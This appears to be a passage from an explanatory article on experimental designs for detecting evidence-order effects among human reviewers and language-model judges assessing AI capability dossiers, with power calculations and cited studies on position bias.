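| 1 | A, for | B, for | D, against | C, against |
| 2 | B, against | C, against | A, for | D, for |
| 3 | C, for | D, for | B, against | A, against |
| 4 | D, against | A, against | C, for | B, for |

Every reader gets two dossiers in each evidence order, and every dossier has two readers in each order. A very cautious reader therefore lowers the average for both orders equally. Each dossier also directly follows every other dossier exactly once, which spreads out any influence of one dossier on the next.

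A regression then separates the influences on each estimate:

Estimate = overall average + reader + dossier + position + δ × order + error

The reader term captures how cautious someone generally is, the dossier term captures how strong the case is, and the position term captures any change between the first dossier of the session and the last. "Order" is +½ when the evidence for a crossing comes last and −½ when the evidence against it comes last, so δ is the order effect in percentage points.

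One square gives only 16 estimates for a regression with 11 coefficients. Four copies of the square, with 16 readers, give 64. Suppose the earlier 20-point standard deviation consists of lasting differences between readers, with a standard deviation of 16, and other variation, with a standard deviation of 12 (16² + 12² = 20²). The regression removes the differences between readers, so the standard error of δ falls to √(144/32 + 144/32), or 3 points. Sixteen readers could then detect an effect of about 9 points instead of 30.

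That calculation assumes that order affects everyone equally, but in Sarnoff's card experiment it strongly affected only a minority. If 30% of readers shift by 38 points and the rest don't shift at all, the standard error with 16 readers is about 5 points, because the estimate depends heavily on how many susceptible readers are on the panel. More dossiers per reader would barely help. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* describes a similar limit in perception research, where using 2 stimuli instead of 1 cut the required sample from 450 people to 300, but using 16 cut it only to 205.

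A mixed-effects regression treats the readers and dossiers as samples from larger groups and lets the order effect vary between readers. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* explains how to plan the sample size for this kind of regression. If each reader judges each dossier only once, the analysis can't distinguish a reader's peculiar reaction to one dossier from random error.

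A developer could also collect the data over several real reviews. If the same six reviewers alternated between the two orders from one model to the next, the developer could detect a 12-point effect after about six reviews, under the assumptions that gave a standard error of 3 points.

### Where the dossiers come from

Past dossiers are realistic, and nobody needs to know the correct answer, because the test compares readers with one another. But experienced staff will recognise a famous model and remember the verdict. The coordinator can change names, dates and scores, moving each score and its pass mark together so that the result means the same thing. People who worked on the original review should still not take part.

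Constructed cases let the coordinator place the evidence just above or below the threshold, where an order effect would do the most harm. For example, two versions of a dossier could be identical except that the estimated acceleration is 1.9 in one and 2.1 in the other. Each version would go to different readers, since anyone who saw both would notice the change. If the change from 1.9 to 2.1 raises readers' average estimate by 5 points and the order of the evidence shifts it by 10, order has twice the effect of the fact that is supposed to decide the case.

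Results from such cases will overstate how often order changes a verdict in ordinary reviews, so readers of the study need to know how the coordinator chose the cases. The radiology review found that 34 studies had applied extra criteria when selecting cases, for instance to find difficult ones, but only 18 explained how.

### Language models as test readers

A language model can read a dossier in dozens of different orders in an afternoon, with no memory of earlier readings. Many researchers already use models as judges, usually to decide which of two answers is better, and have found that the verdict often depends on which answer comes first.

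The standard check is to ask the judge to compare the same two answers twice, swapping their order the second time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports the results for 1,120 pairs of answers and three small models. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 76% of pairs with Llama3-8B, 44% with Qwen-3-4B and 25% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng et al., 2026) shows how swapping the order of two answers separates a judge model's preference from its position bias. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first (odds of 4 to 1) and a 50% chance when A comes second (1 to 1). If the bias multiplies the odds of whichever answer comes first by a constant, that constant must be 2, and the judge's underlying odds for A are 2 to 1, or 67%. If the judge saw only one order, its 80% could reflect a strong preference with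 no bias or a weak preference with a strong bias.

Position also matters when a model scores answers against a list of criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of the criteria changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge tested. Some models favoured the first position and others the last.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to reviewing a capability dossier. They gave models ten experimental results and asked for the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. One result was compelling and the other nine were neutral, and the compelling one appeared first, fourth, seventh or tenth. Putting it first instead of later made no detectable difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. It lowered the odds given by Claude Opus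 5 by about 6% and raised those given by Qwen3, a smaller model answering without written reasoning, by about 17%. For a belief near 50%, these shifts are less than 2 and about 4 percentage points.

The results for the two leading models are reassuring, but the test was easy. The belief-adjustment model predicts no order effect when all but one of the items are neutral, because a neutral item doesn't change the reader's belief. But a real dossier has strong items on both sides. The AI model with the most accurate forecasts overall also had the largest position bias, so accuracy doesn't rule out order effects.

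Conflicting evidence seems to be harder for models. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) describes tests in which an image and a written description disagreed, and swapping their order changed the models' answers. When the models were told to trust the image, the order effect was still between 89% and 145% of its original size.

None of this shows how people would react to the same dossier. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave two older models a probability task that people had already done. The order of the questions affected the models more than it affected people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was 0.33 for people, 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one order, all 210 of Claude's answers were exactly 100%, so a developer who used Claude to predict how much a panel's opinions would vary would have predicted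 no variation.

Models can also show an effect that is not detected in people. In a housing survey reported in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), question order shifted the estimates from four models but had no detectable effect on people, although the study did not directly test the difference between models and people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite a comparison of models with 156 earlier experiments. The models gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Hullman and colleagues consider simulated participants useful for planning a study, or for making its estimates more precise when combined with human data, but not for confirming a result in place of people. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human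 Psychology*, recommend checking models against human responses for every new application.

A developer can therefore use models to check whether a reordered dossier still makes sense and which sections seem most sensitive to their position before running the experiment with human reviewers.

When a model helps prepare the evidence, its own order effects can influence what reviewers see. Anthropic used Claude to find and summarise the examples of failures in the Mythos Preview system card, and people then vetted them. Vetting can remove a misleading example, but it doesn't reveal better ones that Claude passed over. Anthropic could test for order effects with little effort by giving Claude the same internal reports in several random orders and checking whether it picks the same examples.

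### What to publish

A developer should publish the orders it used, how it assigned reviewers to them, and each reviewer's anonymized first and final estimates, because averages alone can mislead. Suppose three reviewers who read the evidence for a crossing last give estimates of 8%, 15% and 40%, and three who read the evidence against it last give 5%, 9% and 12%. The averages differ by about 12 points, but only by about 3 without the reviewer who said 40%. That reviewer may be unusually sensitive to order or may have noticed something the others missed, so an outsider would want to see that reviewer's reasoning.

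The first estimates matter because discussion may bring everyone to 12%, and the final figures would then show neither the disagreement nor any order effect. The developer should also state the smallest effect it had decided, before the review, to treat as important, and give the confidence interval even when the result is not significant. It could publish these figures even when it has to redact most of the evidence, because they don't reveal how it trains its models.
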